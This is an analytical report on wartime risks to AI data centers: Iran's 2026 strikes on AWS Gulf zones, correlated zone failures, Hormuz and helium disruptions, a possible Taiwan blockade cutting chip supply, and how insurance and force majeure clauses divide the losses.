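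Some analysts call infrastructure globally critical if losing it would have a debilitating effect on many countries in several regions. It may operate as a worldwide system, like SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for payments. It may provide something that nothing else does, like the seed vault on Svalbard in the Arctic. Or it may be a chokepoint, like the Suez Canal or Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.

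Kallenborn and Willis then sort the harm into five kinds: deaths and injuries, economic losses, failures of government, damage to ecosystems, and loss of human capabilities such as security and freedom. For each kind, an analyst asks how intense the harm would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last. These factors trade off against each other. All of GPS could fail for a fraction of a second without much consequence, whereas a permanent 25 percent cut in the Suez Canal's capacity could do immense economic damage. They set no thresholds because they regard that as a political choice, so the framework helps analysts ask questions about a site but is nearly useless for ranking sites.

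Analysts' main finding is that a country that relies on infrastructure abroad usually has no legal power over how the host protects it, so protecting it becomes a job for diplomats and armed forces instead of interior ministries. The host may also prefer to spend its money on other things. An attacker can hurt many enemies by hitting one target, but may hold back if it uses the same infrastructure. Russia, for example, would harm its own trade by disrupting the Panama Canal.

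The study mentions data centers only in passing, as parts of the internet, and includes none among its 13 examples, although Fortune described it as covering them. Today's Gulf data centers fall short of the study's test, since the people who lost services in March were mostly in the Gulf. A 5-gigawatt campus serving South Asia and East Africa would come much closer to meeting it. Shared use would do little to protect that campus, because American sanctions keep Iran from buying Amazon's cloud services, so Iran loses almost nothing when they fail. Kallenborn told Fortune that after talks with high-ranking officials in many countries, his impression was that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

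### Why availability zones failed

When AWS opened its UAE region in 2022, it said that each of the three zones had its own power, cooling and physical security. It had placed them far enough apart to keep customers' services running through a local failure, and near enough to exchange data with very little delay. Because of the speed of light in fiber, zones can't be more than 100 kilometers apart if data must make the round trip between them within a millisecond. That distance is ample protection against a fire or a burst pipe, but very little against a war that covers the whole country.

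Suppose, for illustration, that each of three zones has a 2 percent chance of loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing at least two in the same year is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent.

The 2 percent could instead come entirely from war, with a 5 percent chance of war each year and a 40 percent chance of losing each zone in a war. Each zone's yearly risk is still 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percent, so anyone who checks the zones one at a time will see no difference. But the chance of losing at least two of the three is now 0.05 × (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³), or about 1.8 percent, which is about fifteen times the chance if the zones failed independently.

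| Chance in one year | Independent losses | Losses from war |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a particular zone | 2% | 2% |
| Losing at least one of three | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Losing at least two | 0.12% | 1.8% |
| Losing all three | 0.0008% | 0.32% |

The war column has more years without losses, but its bad years are much worse. Once a customer has lost one zone, the chance of losing at least one of the other two is 64 percent, compared with 4 percent if the losses are independent. Different inputs would change the size of the gap but not its direction, so long as each zone's yearly risk is small. The calculation makes the real design look safer than it is, because it assumes a zone works normally unless something hits it. The UAE's third zone was impaired without being hit.

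A fourth zone in the same country would cut the chance of losing everything only from 0.32 to 0.13 percent, while a copy outside the war, with its own independent 2 percent risk, would cut it to 0.006 percent. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* advises keeping copies outside the affected region, but in the Gulf the copy also has to be outside the war. A UAE customer with a spare copy in Bahrain would have lost access to both, since the same war reached both regions. AWS leaves remote backups to its customers, as Christian notes, so they had to notice this risk on their own.

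### Three hits among 233 data centers

People who think the danger is overblown often argue that the risk to any one data center must be small because Iran hit only three of the Gulf's 233, or 1.3 percent. The total comes from DC Byte, whose figures Semafor published on March 19, 2026. DC Byte said "only a handful" of sites had been affected, and the figure of three matches AWS's count of its own damaged facilities. DC Byte's chief executive, Bernard Johnson, saw no systemic weakness in the region's data centers. *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, had predicted on March 10 that most investors would continue to see the risk as manageable.

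Analysts made these judgments less than three weeks into the war, before the second Bahrain zone failed and six months before AWS announced that it could not recover some customers' data. By September, AWS had reported damage or disruption in at least five of the six zones in its two Gulf regions. The count also depends on what qualifies as a hit. Atalan mentions that debris from an interception slightly damaged an Oracle building in Dubai, which may explain why Iran claimed a strike and Dubai denied it.

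DC Byte's count of 233 data centers is also doubtful. The Gulf's data center association counts only 26 in the UAE, which has about 45 percent of the region's capacity, so DC Byte probably includes many small or unfinished sites. Iran directly hit two of the 26 UAE data centers, or about 8 percent, six times the quoted rate.

A more basic problem is that the fraction depends on Iran's choice of targets as well as on the buildings' safety. According to Soliman, Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones through May 6, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through. He takes this as evidence that defending data centers is feasible. But those 403 impacts damaged only three data centers, which also means that Iran was mostly aiming at other things. Atalan agrees that data centers were not Iran's main military targets. Iranian officials have since threatened to give them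 a higher priority, and analysts can't predict the results of that change using a rate from a war in which data centers were a low priority.

If each of the 233 sites were a separate trial, three hits would put the true hit rate between about 0.3 and 3.7 percent. But the hits all fell on one company within about a day, so they are closer to a single event, and the sample is really one war. An attacker also targeted a data center early in the Russian invasion of Ukraine, but two wars are still too few to estimate a rate.

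The 1.3 percent figure suggests that most small, locally owned data centers would get through a similar war undamaged. Later wars could also do less harm, since the Gulf states may defend data centers better and customers now know to keep copies abroad. But the figure can't be used to estimate the risk to a gigawatt campus with American partners, because no such campus was operating when Iran attacked. Iran has already threatened a site of that size by name, so 1.3 percent looks more like a minimum than an estimate of the risk there.

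## How can a regional war cut off chips, materials, power and cables?

A regional war can cut off a data center's supplies and users without damaging the data center itself. A blockade of an island that makes chips could hold up its next chips, a closed strait could delay its new transformer, and a cut cable could disconnect many of its users. The 2026 Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz and stopped the world's largest gas complex, which cut off about a third of the world's helium. Chipmakers have no good substitute for helium, but those in East Asia kept producing because they could buy it from other suppliers. If a war closed off Taiwan, buyers of advanced AI chips would have almost no other suppliers.

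### A strait that is mostly shut

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through it before the war. Iran declared it closed to "hostile" shipping on February 28, then attacked merchant ships and laid mines. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait together lost an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity, according to Farsakh at CSIS.

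The strait was still mostly shut in early December, though traffic counts differ. International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Status Today* gives an average of seven commercial ships a day, about 8 percent of the 85 a day before the crisis. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) gives figures from the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats. The center reported about 32 crossings a day with American help in late November, or 23 percent of the 138 vessels a day in 2025. Ships that switch off their tracking signals may explain much of the gap, since they would appear in naval records but not in commercial tracking data. Projectiles had hit 17 tankers in the strait since the start of November.

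The closure does little harm to a data center that is already running in the Gulf and has its own fuel. David Bellman of the analytics company SynMax argues in EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* that data centers don't depend on global shipping, and that power gets cheaper inside the Gulf when oil and gas can't leave. But the UAE gets a large share of its gas by pipeline from Qatar, through a processing plant at Ras Laffan, the complex that Iran hit in March. A strike in one Gulf state can therefore threaten another's electricity even if it doesn't disrupt shipping.

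GPUs are light and valuable enough to fly, but the transformers, turbines and generators needed to build a data center are heavy and usually come by sea. Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said on December 5 that two planned gas expansions would be late because specialized equipment was delayed getting through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Arab News' *Qatar to begin LNG production from North Field East expansion*. Data center builders order some of the same kinds of machinery. The UAE has ports outside the strait, at Fujairah and Khor Fakkan, and Saudi Arabia has ports on the Red Sea. Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait have no ports outside the strait, so heavy cargo that avoids it has to come overland.

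There is less evidence that freight problems have delayed data centers themselves. The first part of Stargate UAE, for example, stayed roughly on schedule. The operators who have put off investment decisions seem at least as worried about missiles as about shipping.

### Helium

Qatar chills natural gas into a liquid (LNG) at Ras Laffan, on its northeastern coast, so that tankers can carry it. Processing the gas also yields helium. In March, Iranian missiles damaged two of the site's LNG production lines, called trains, and Pearl, a plant that turns gas into liquid fuels. The two trains account for roughly 13 million of Qatar's 77 million tonnes of annual LNG capacity, or about 17 percent. QatarEnergy, the state company, first estimated that repairs would take three to five years. Al-Kaabi, who also runs the company, now expects the trains back in about three years, in mid to late 2029, and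 Pearl within weeks, according to The National's *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026).

The closure of the strait, more than missile damage, was holding back most of Qatar's gas and probably most of its helium. In June, when a short-lived memorandum seemed about to reopen the strait, a person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the undamaged units could reach full output within a month (gCaptain, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, said the helium shortage would probably end the day after the strait opened (Marketplace, *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'*, 2026).

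That may be a little optimistic. Qatar has not said how badly the strikes damaged the helium equipment, and Ras Laffan did not answer questions about it for CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, so if its output fell by 17 percent, in line with LNG, the world would lose between 5 and 6 percent of its supply until 2029. That would keep prices up but would be a far smaller problem than buyers had in 2026.

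Chip factories, known as fabs, use helium to cool silicon wafers during processing and to find leaks. The physicist Moses Chan says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that another unreactive gas such as neon could do the cooling, but at perhaps 10,000 times the price. Liquid helium has to stay at about −269°C in transit, and any that escapes cannot be recovered. Suppliers keep their large reserves in underground salt caverns. The US government sold its own reserve in 2024.

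Helium spot prices tripled during the shortage, and American exports rose 70 percent, CBS News reported in October. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said one of its three suppliers was rationing helium. Several governments also kept more for themselves. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, according to Global News' *Helium designated a critical material in the U.S. amid global supply risk*. China moved to stop its own exports on July 10, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's temporary helium export ban*.

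Taiwan appeared to be the most exposed. Its chipmakers got nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Their dependence had grown despite widespread talk of resilient supply chains. But by July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, a switch that took little more than four months, according to customs data cited in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

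### The chip shortage that didn't happen

In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant, despite fears in March that fabs would have to stop. Her statement is weak evidence by itself, since companies don't report shutdowns to chemists. The assurance from the Korean memory maker SK Hynix that it had almost no chance of being affected is also weak evidence.

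Output is much better evidence, and it indicates that TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) was not short of an essential gas. TSMC shipped about 4.5 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, some 10 percent more than in the second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC*. It also raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year from more than 30 percent in April to slightly more than 40 percent in July. By October it expected about 44 percent, the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported.

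In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, also said that the war would probably raise the price of some chemicals and gases and might hurt profits. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.2 percent in the first quarter, 67.7 in the second and 66.4 in the third. The company had forecast the third-quarter dip and attributed it mainly to starting up a new manufacturing process. Any effect of the war on TSMC's costs was too small to see in these figures.

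Helium is probably a very small part of the cost of an advanced wafer, so a fab can pay three times the price, while a university laboratory can't. TSMC also had helium stocks and several suppliers. ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026) reports that UBS analysts predicted in April that tight helium supplies would cause TSMC only limited disruption, and they were right. They also expected AI spending to hold up unless the conflict dragged on. The conflict did drag on, but demand for AI chips kept growing. Suppliers are still drawing down their reserves, though, and CBS News notes that the United States can't replace Qatari helium indefinitely.

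Circuit boards were affected more than chips. These layered boards connect the components inside a server, and they need a high-purity resin that comes largely from the Saudi chemical company Sabic. Disruption at Saudi Arabia's Jubail petrochemical complex tightened the resin supply. EnterpriseAM reports that the price of copper foil, another ingredient, rose about 30 percent, and that total input costs rose by as much as 40 percent in some parts of the industry. The war did not cause all of these increases, since AI demand was already pushing up prices for the same materials. Circuit boards make up a small share of a server's price, and the figures don't suggest that the higher costs kept any servers from being built.

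Bromine, which manufacturers use to etch circuit patterns, was another worry. Israel and Jordan supply roughly two-thirds of it, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Both countries extract it from the Dead Sea and can ship it from the Mediterranean or the Red Sea, so the closure of Hormuz doesn't directly affect its supply.

### Cables through two narrow seas

Undersea cables carry more than 95 percent of international data traffic, Karam writes in *Murky Waters*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute. The cables connecting the Gulf with Africa and much of Asia run through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz.

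In early 2024, four cables in the Red Sea failed. The Houthis had hit a cargo ship, the Rubymar, with missiles, and it dragged its anchor across the cable routes before it sank. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the failures affected a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia and Europe. Operators moved most of this traffic onto other cables, so far less was lost, and users mostly noticed slower connections.

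One drifting ship seems to have damaged those cables by accident, but an Iranian official threatened the region's cables in October 2026, so future damage could be deliberate. Repairs are also slow in a war zone, where a repair ship is an easy target because it has to stay still for days. Karam notes that 2Africa, the longest cable in the world, still has a gap off Yemen because it is difficult to work there.

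A cut cable does limited harm to AI. A training run can continue over a slow external link once the data has arrived, and inference for local users doesn't leave the country. The harm falls mainly on the distant users in South Asia and East Africa whom the Gulf hopes to serve. If rerouted traffic travels an extra 10,000 kilometers each way, a round trip takes another 100 milliseconds, which eliminates the Gulf's latency advantage over Virginia. The harm is more serious if all of a small state's few cables fail together. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are more exposed to this than the UAE or Oman, which have coasts outside the Strait of Hormuz.

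Gulf states have begun to add cable routes. A cable now links the UAE directly with Kenya, the Qatari telecoms company Ooredoo has signed an agreement for a cable joining seven countries around the Gulf, and Saudi Arabia and Syria have discussed a land route to Europe that would avoid the Red Sea. Satellites can maintain government communications, but they can't carry the traffic of a large data center.

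### How a design becomes an AI server

The Gulf supplies things that chip factories consume. Taiwan has the factories.

Nvidia does much of its AI chip design in California, using American software, and sends the finished designs to TSMC as data. A war in Asia would not stop the design work, but it could stop TSMC from making the chips.

TSMC then builds the circuits on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimeters across, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each wafer goes through at least a thousand operations over roughly three months. More than 70 percent of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, and the share for leading AI chips is even higher.

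The next step is packaging. A GPU needs very fast memory right beside it, and most of that memory comes from South Korea. TSMC mounts the GPU and memory chips on a thin base that carries thousands of tiny connections between them, and it does most of this work in Taiwan too. In 2025 it was still sending GPU wafers from its Arizona plant to Taiwan for packaging, so those chips crossed the Pacific twice.

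Finally, companies such as Foxconn and Quanta fit the packages onto circuit boards, add cooling and power supplies, and assemble the servers and racks. These companies are Taiwanese but have large factories in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. This is the only manufacturing step that could continue without Taiwan, for as long as packaged chips lasted. TSMC's stock would not help much. The company held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but this included unfinished wafers, and much of it was in Taiwan.

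### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could cut Taiwan off without landing troops. Analysts distinguish three ways it could put pressure on the island, which would affect chip supplies quite differently.

*How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* (Lin, Hart et al., 2024), a CSIS study, describes a quarantine as a law-enforcement operation to control traffic in an area. China's coast guard and customs officers would carry it out. China might announce that ships bound for Taiwan must file customs papers with Beijing, then stop and search those that don't. Most trade could continue. China would aim to show that it decides who enters and leaves, and to make it awkward for Washington to answer a customs inspection with warships. Chips mostly leave Taiwan by air, so shipments might continue, at least until insurers and airlines judged the risk too high.

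A blockade is a military operation in which warships, aircraft, submarines and mines stop traffic to and from the island. It is an act of war under international law. Even if the fabs are undamaged, fuel and chemicals can't get in and chips can't get out.

If China invaded Taiwan, chip production there would almost certainly stop in the first days, and it might not resume, whoever governed the island afterwards. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its fabs depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had an interest in saying so, but ASML's engineers probably would not service the fabs' machines for an occupying army.

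One of these cases can turn into another. A quarantine that shipping companies defy might become a blockade within days, so a government that plans only for a quarantine is taking a large risk.

### Ten days of gas

Taiwan generates more than 40 percent of its electricity from natural gas, almost all of it imported by ship as LNG, and it closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025. Much of the LNG used to come from Qatar, so the 2026 war partly tested how Taiwan copes with disrupted imports. In April, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough LNG through at least May and was looking for more in other regions. The company's output has risen in every quarter since, so any power problems did not significantly affect its fabs.

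When Qatar's tankers stopped, others could replace them because the sea around Taiwan was open. A blockade would be harder to withstand, because having more suppliers would make no difference if their ships couldn't reach the island.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025), a CSIS study, used 26 wargames to examine a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Players represented China, Taiwan and the United States, and the researchers varied how far each side was willing to escalate, from boarding merchant ships to a wider war. They assumed that Taiwan's stocks of gas would last about ten days, its coal about seven weeks and its oil about twenty weeks. Without resupply, electricity eventually fell to around a fifth of normal, which is not enough to run factories. Convoys could bring in fuel, but with losses of ships and lives. Every scenario produced casualties, and the researchers found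 that even limited blockades were hard to keep from escalating.

Wargame results are not forecasts, because they depend on the rules that the designers write for submarines, mines and missiles, and on players who know that no lives are at stake. The fuel figures are more reliable because they come from the size of Taiwan's tanks and coal yards, and they matter most for chip supply. TSMC alone uses nearly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. After two weeks the government would have to choose between powering the fabs and powering refrigerators, and a power cut ruins many of the wafers that are partway through the three months they take to make.

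*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), an earlier study by the same three researchers, examined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most of its 24 runs, Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped China from taking the island, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and Taiwan was left without electricity or basic services. For the first year or more, chip buyers would be in much the same position whether the defense succeeded or failed.

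A blockade could also cut data links. Taiwan relies on about 15 international cables. In February 2023, Chinese ships severed both cables serving Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, and people there waited about 50 days for a proper connection.

### What a Taiwan war would cost

In the most quoted estimate, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of the world's economic output in the first year, and the cost of a blockade at about 5 percent (*Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, 2024).

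| Fall in output, first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | about 10% | 5% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |

The model adds up the loss of Taiwan's chips, the breakdown of trade between China and the allies of the United States, and a fall in financial markets. Its war case assumes that the United States joins the fighting. Different choices would change the total by trillions. For instance, a blockade that ended in a month would cost far less than 5 percent, and one that turned into a war would fall under the war case.

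Vest, Kratz and Goujon (2022) of the research firm Rhodium Group earlier estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because Rhodium left out sanctions and any military response, and counted the activity a blockade would disrupt rather than the resulting fall in output. Its figure is better read as a minimum.

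Both estimates predate most of the AI boom. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 43 percent of TSMC's revenue at the end of 2023 and 66 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A sudden stop in chip supply would now also hit the companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and the stock market investors who have bet on them. The chip part of the Bloomberg figure is probably too low for 2026, though it is unclear by how much.

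### Chips from somewhere else

TSMC is building abroad faster than ever. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion, though when the plants start production matters more than how much TSMC spends.

| Plant | Status in 2026 | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | Running since late 2024 | 4-nanometer chips now |
| Arizona, second fab | Built; installing equipment | 3-nanometer chips from the third quarter of 2027 |
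| Arizona, third fab | Under construction | 2028 at the earliest |
| Arizona, fourth fab and packaging plant | TSMC was seeking a permit in January | No date |
| Japan, second fab | Planned | 3-nanometer chips in 2028 |
| Texas | TSMC is assessing sites | No date |

A smaller number of nanometers means a newer process. The dates for the second and third Arizona fabs come from Wallstreetcn and Taiwan's United Daily News, and Focus Taiwan (2026) reported the permit application.

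Taiwan will stay ahead of TSMC's overseas sites. The company plans 13 new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, against five or six overseas, so about 70 percent of its new plants will be on the island. It also starts each new process in Taiwan, close to its research teams. Two-nanometer production began there at the end of 2025, when Arizona was still making 4-nanometer chips. In 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. The plan has grown since, but the 30 percent figure was for the finished site, and a new process takes more than five years to go from development to volume production.

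In an emergency, TSMC's first Arizona fab could make about 4.8 million GPUs a year if it made nothing else. This assumes the originally planned output of 20,000 wafers a month. A large AI chip covers about 800 square millimeters, so about 60 fit on a wafer. If two-thirds of them work and each GPU uses two, a wafer yields 20 GPUs, and the fab could make 400,000 a month. A year's output would be enough for about 6 gigawatts of data centers at the ratio of GPUs to power in du's cluster in Dubai.

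This is an upper limit. To reach it, TSMC would have to turn away every other customer of that fab, and Nvidia would have to go back to designs that suit an older process. The biggest obstacle is packaging the chips. TSMC has no date for its Arizona packaging plant, and the one that the American company Amkor is building nearby should start production in about 2028. Intel and a few others can do similar work, but on a smaller scale and only after months of testing. Until one of the Arizona plants opens, a blockade could leave the state with many good wafers and no way to finish most of them.

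Samsung and Intel both make advanced chips outside Taiwan, but their processes differ from TSMC's, so engineers would need a year or more to redo much of a design before moving it to either company. The memory would still have to come mostly from South Korea, which is close to Taiwan and gets about 70 percent of its crude oil from the Middle East. A Gulf war at the same time as a Taiwan war would therefore be much worse than either alone.

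### If the chips stop coming

A blockade would stop growth in computing capacity, and AI companies have planned for that growth to be very fast. The loss would be easy to underestimate because chips already in data centers outside the war zone would keep working, so AI services would not go offline right away.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling about every ten months. Suppose that pace would have continued. Suppose also that 9 percent of chips fail each year. That rate comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which counted 220 faults in GPUs or their memory among 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. It is probably on the high side, because technicians can fix some faults. Setting the compute installed on the day deliveries stop at 100, the result looks like this:

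| Months later | No war | No new chips | A fifth of the old supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 152 | 95 | 104 |
| 12 | 230 | 91 | 109 |
| 24 | 528 | 83 | 117 |

After a year without new chips, the world would have 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years 16 percent. The last column assumes that deliveries continue at a fifth of their prewar level, which is roughly what emergency production in Arizona and Korea might achieve. This makes little difference because, when the stock of compute doubles every ten months, most of the compute the world would have had comes from chips that haven't been made yet.

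The table's "no war" case is a little optimistic, since shortages of power or money might have slowed growth anyway. The table also counts time from when deliveries stop, which would be some weeks after a blockade began, because packaged chips and half-built servers already outside Taiwan would still be on their way to customers.

Better software would partly offset a cut in chip supply. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, the same chips would do 2.8 times as much useful work after a year. Combined growth from hardware and software would still slow from about 6.5-fold a year to about 2.6-fold, so doubling would take nearly nine months instead of a little over four. The slowdown may be worse, because researchers also need compute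 for the experiments that lead to better methods.

Owners would then have to ration their GPUs. A GPU that is training a new model can't serve customers, who bring in revenue immediately. Large training runs would probably shrink first, and rental prices would rise for older chips that companies would otherwise have retired. Countries would fare very differently depending on the chips they had installed before the war, which matters greatly for the competition between the United States and China. Most of the Gulf's planned gigawatts of data center capacity have no chips yet. If a war over Taiwan began before those chips arrived, Abu Dhabi could have a campus with land, cooling and its own gas plant but very few chips, even if Iran had not attacked it.

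## What do attacks cost, and who bears the loss?

In the first month of the war, the Iranian strikes cost Amazon no more than about four days of its cloud profits. Amazon's customers, companies building new sites, and the Gulf states bear losses that are much harder to count. Ordinary property insurance excludes war, so the owner of a damaged data center usually pays for the repairs, and standard contracts leave most other losses with whoever suffers them.

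| Kind of loss | Who usually bears it | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment | The owner | Repairs and new servers |
| Cloud revenue | The cloud company | Customers don't pay for services they can't use |
| Customers' sales and data | The customer | Apps go offline and files disappear |
| Construction delays | The builder, then its lenders | Interest builds up before any rent comes in |
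| Insurance and security | The owner, then tenants through higher rent | Premiums rise and sites need protection |
| Investment that goes elsewhere | The host state | Companies build in safer countries |

### What Amazon lost

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to American regulators, includes charges for damaged data centers in the Middle East in "other operating expense," which totaled $447 million for the first three months of 2026. That total also includes other assets that lost value and the gradual write-off of intangible assets, and Amazon did not give a separate figure for the damage. The total was $308 million a year earlier, so if the other items held steady, the damage came to about $139 million. If they shrank, it could be as high as about $447 million.

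The charge covers only damage up to March 31, so it leaves out the failure of the second Bahrain zone in April and the missile strike that Iran claimed in July. It also reflects the equipment's book value. Companies typically depreciate servers to zero over five or six years, so a new server costs far more than a four-year-old one is worth on paper. Replacements count as capital spending, where their cost would be hard to notice because Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

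Amazon also gave up revenue by waiving all March charges in the UAE region and later suspending billing in both regions. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) puts the waived March charges at about $150 million. Rallies' *Drone Strikes Force AWS to Absorb $150M Loss, Insurance Excludes War Damages* gives the same figure but calls it customer credits. The figure is a press estimate, and the two reports may well share a source. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, says Amazon removed the March usage records from its billing tools, so customers would have trouble checking the figure.

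The $150 million in waived charges is Amazon's lost revenue, so adding lost revenue to it would count the same loss twice. Amazon probably lost much less than that in each later month, because many customers moved to AWS regions in Europe or Asia and now pay for servers there.

Even if the whole $447 million was war damage, the charge and the waived bills add up to less than $600 million. AWS made an operating profit of $14.2 billion in the same quarter, or about $157 million a day, and Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's profit rose to $16.6 billion in the second quarter. Amazon's shares fell 1.6 percent in early trading after the strikes, according to CBS News' *Amazon says drones hit 3 of its Middle East data centers*. That is about $37 billion of market value, some 60 times the highest plausible loss. But Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's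 exposure* that the share price recovered within days, so investors seem to have quickly concluded that the loss was small relative to profit.

The attacks still cost Iran far less than they cost Amazon. DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) compares the price of one drone with the $150 million in bills Amazon waived, which exaggerates the gap because defenders shot down most of the drones. By Soliman's count, about one drone in 21 got through. At $30,000 per drone, Iran spent roughly $600,000 for each one that got through, and less than $2 million for the three that damaged Amazon's sites. The waived bills alone were about 80 times that amount.

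Tech Newsday reported that one Amazon site lost 14 racks of servers. Ordinary racks might cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, so those 14 were probably worth several million dollars. The same hit would cost an AI campus far more, because a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs costs roughly $3 million and 14 such racks would cost about $42 million.

### What customers lost

Customers' losses depended mostly on whether they had kept copies of their data elsewhere. Careem restored its services overnight by moving to other AWS regions. When its website went down, the business news outlet EnterpriseAM moved it to another region and restored missing data by hand from its office computers. The food delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa also had outages.

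Some companies lost service without having a contract with Amazon. Snowflake sells data software that runs on AWS. According to its AWS incident report, its customers in the UAE region might have been unable to sign in or run queries. Snowflake could only pass on Amazon's estimate that the repair might take a day or more.

A waived cloud bill covers little of a customer's losses from an outage. Suppose a delivery company earns $1 million a month through an app and pays AWS $20,000 a month to run it. A three-day outage would cost the company about $100,000 in sales, but Amazon's waiver would return at most $20,000, however long the outage lasted that month.

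No public total exists for customers' losses, and their size can't be estimated from the $150 million. A bank's cloud bill is tiny compared with the value of the payments it processes in the cloud.

### How force majeure clauses divide the loss

A force majeure clause excuses a party from a contractual duty when an event beyond its control, such as a war, prevents it from performing it. AWS's standard customer agreement includes one, which lists war and terrorism. AWS's service guarantees also exclude outages caused by such events, and the agreement caps the company's liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous year. Amazon therefore probably owed its customers no compensation, and waiving their bills was mostly a commercial decision. Larger customers can negotiate different terms.

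A force majeure clause excuses a delay caused by war but doesn't compensate either side for its losses. Suppose a builder has promised a tenant 100 megawatts by December, and a war holds up the builder's transformers at sea until June. The clause gives the builder six more months and protects it from late penalties. The tenant pays no rent in the meantime, but it has no computing capacity either, and the builder still owes interest to its bank. Many such clauses let either side cancel if the delay lasts long enough.

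To excuse a builder under a force majeure clause, courts generally require that the event prevented the work, so higher shipping or insurance costs usually aren't enough. It is also hard to call an attack unforeseeable once similar attacks have happened. A company that signed a Gulf contract in 2025 could argue that nobody expected missiles to hit data centers, but one that signs in December 2026 needs to settle in writing who pays if they do.

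### Why insurance often doesn't pay

Insurers use premiums from many customers to cover the few who have losses in any one year. War can damage thousands of insured buildings at once, just as it can disable two availability zones at once, so insurers exclude it from ordinary property policies. Policies that replace lost income usually have the same exclusion, so a bank whose cloud provider was bombed may not be covered by its own policy either.

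Rallies concludes that Amazon had to cover the repairs and credits itself. That is likely but not certain, since Amazon could have bought separate war insurance. Amazon's quarterly report mentions "self-insurance liabilities," which means it sets aside money for some risks instead of insuring against them.

Whether an attack counts as war can be disputed, and the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. In 1970 Palestinian hijackers blew up a Pan Am jet in Cairo. An American appeals court ruled in 1974 that this wasn't an act of war because the hijackers didn't belong to a government, so the airline's ordinary insurers had to pay. That argument is hard to make about Iran's strikes, because the Revolutionary Guards are part of a state and claimed several of them. A Houthi strike on a data center in Riyadh would be harder to classify, because the Houthis govern much of Yemen's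 population but aren't its recognized government, and the legal dispute could last for years.

Insurers may also refuse to pay for cyberattacks they consider acts of war. New Jersey courts ruled that the drugmaker Merck's insurers could not use a war exclusion to deny a claim of about $1.4 billion over the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US government blamed on Russia. Insurers have since tightened the wording of these exclusions. According to MEPEI, a Middle East research institute, many cyber policies in the Gulf exclude or limit cover for war and state-sponsored attacks, and far fewer companies there have cyber insurance than in the United States or Britain.

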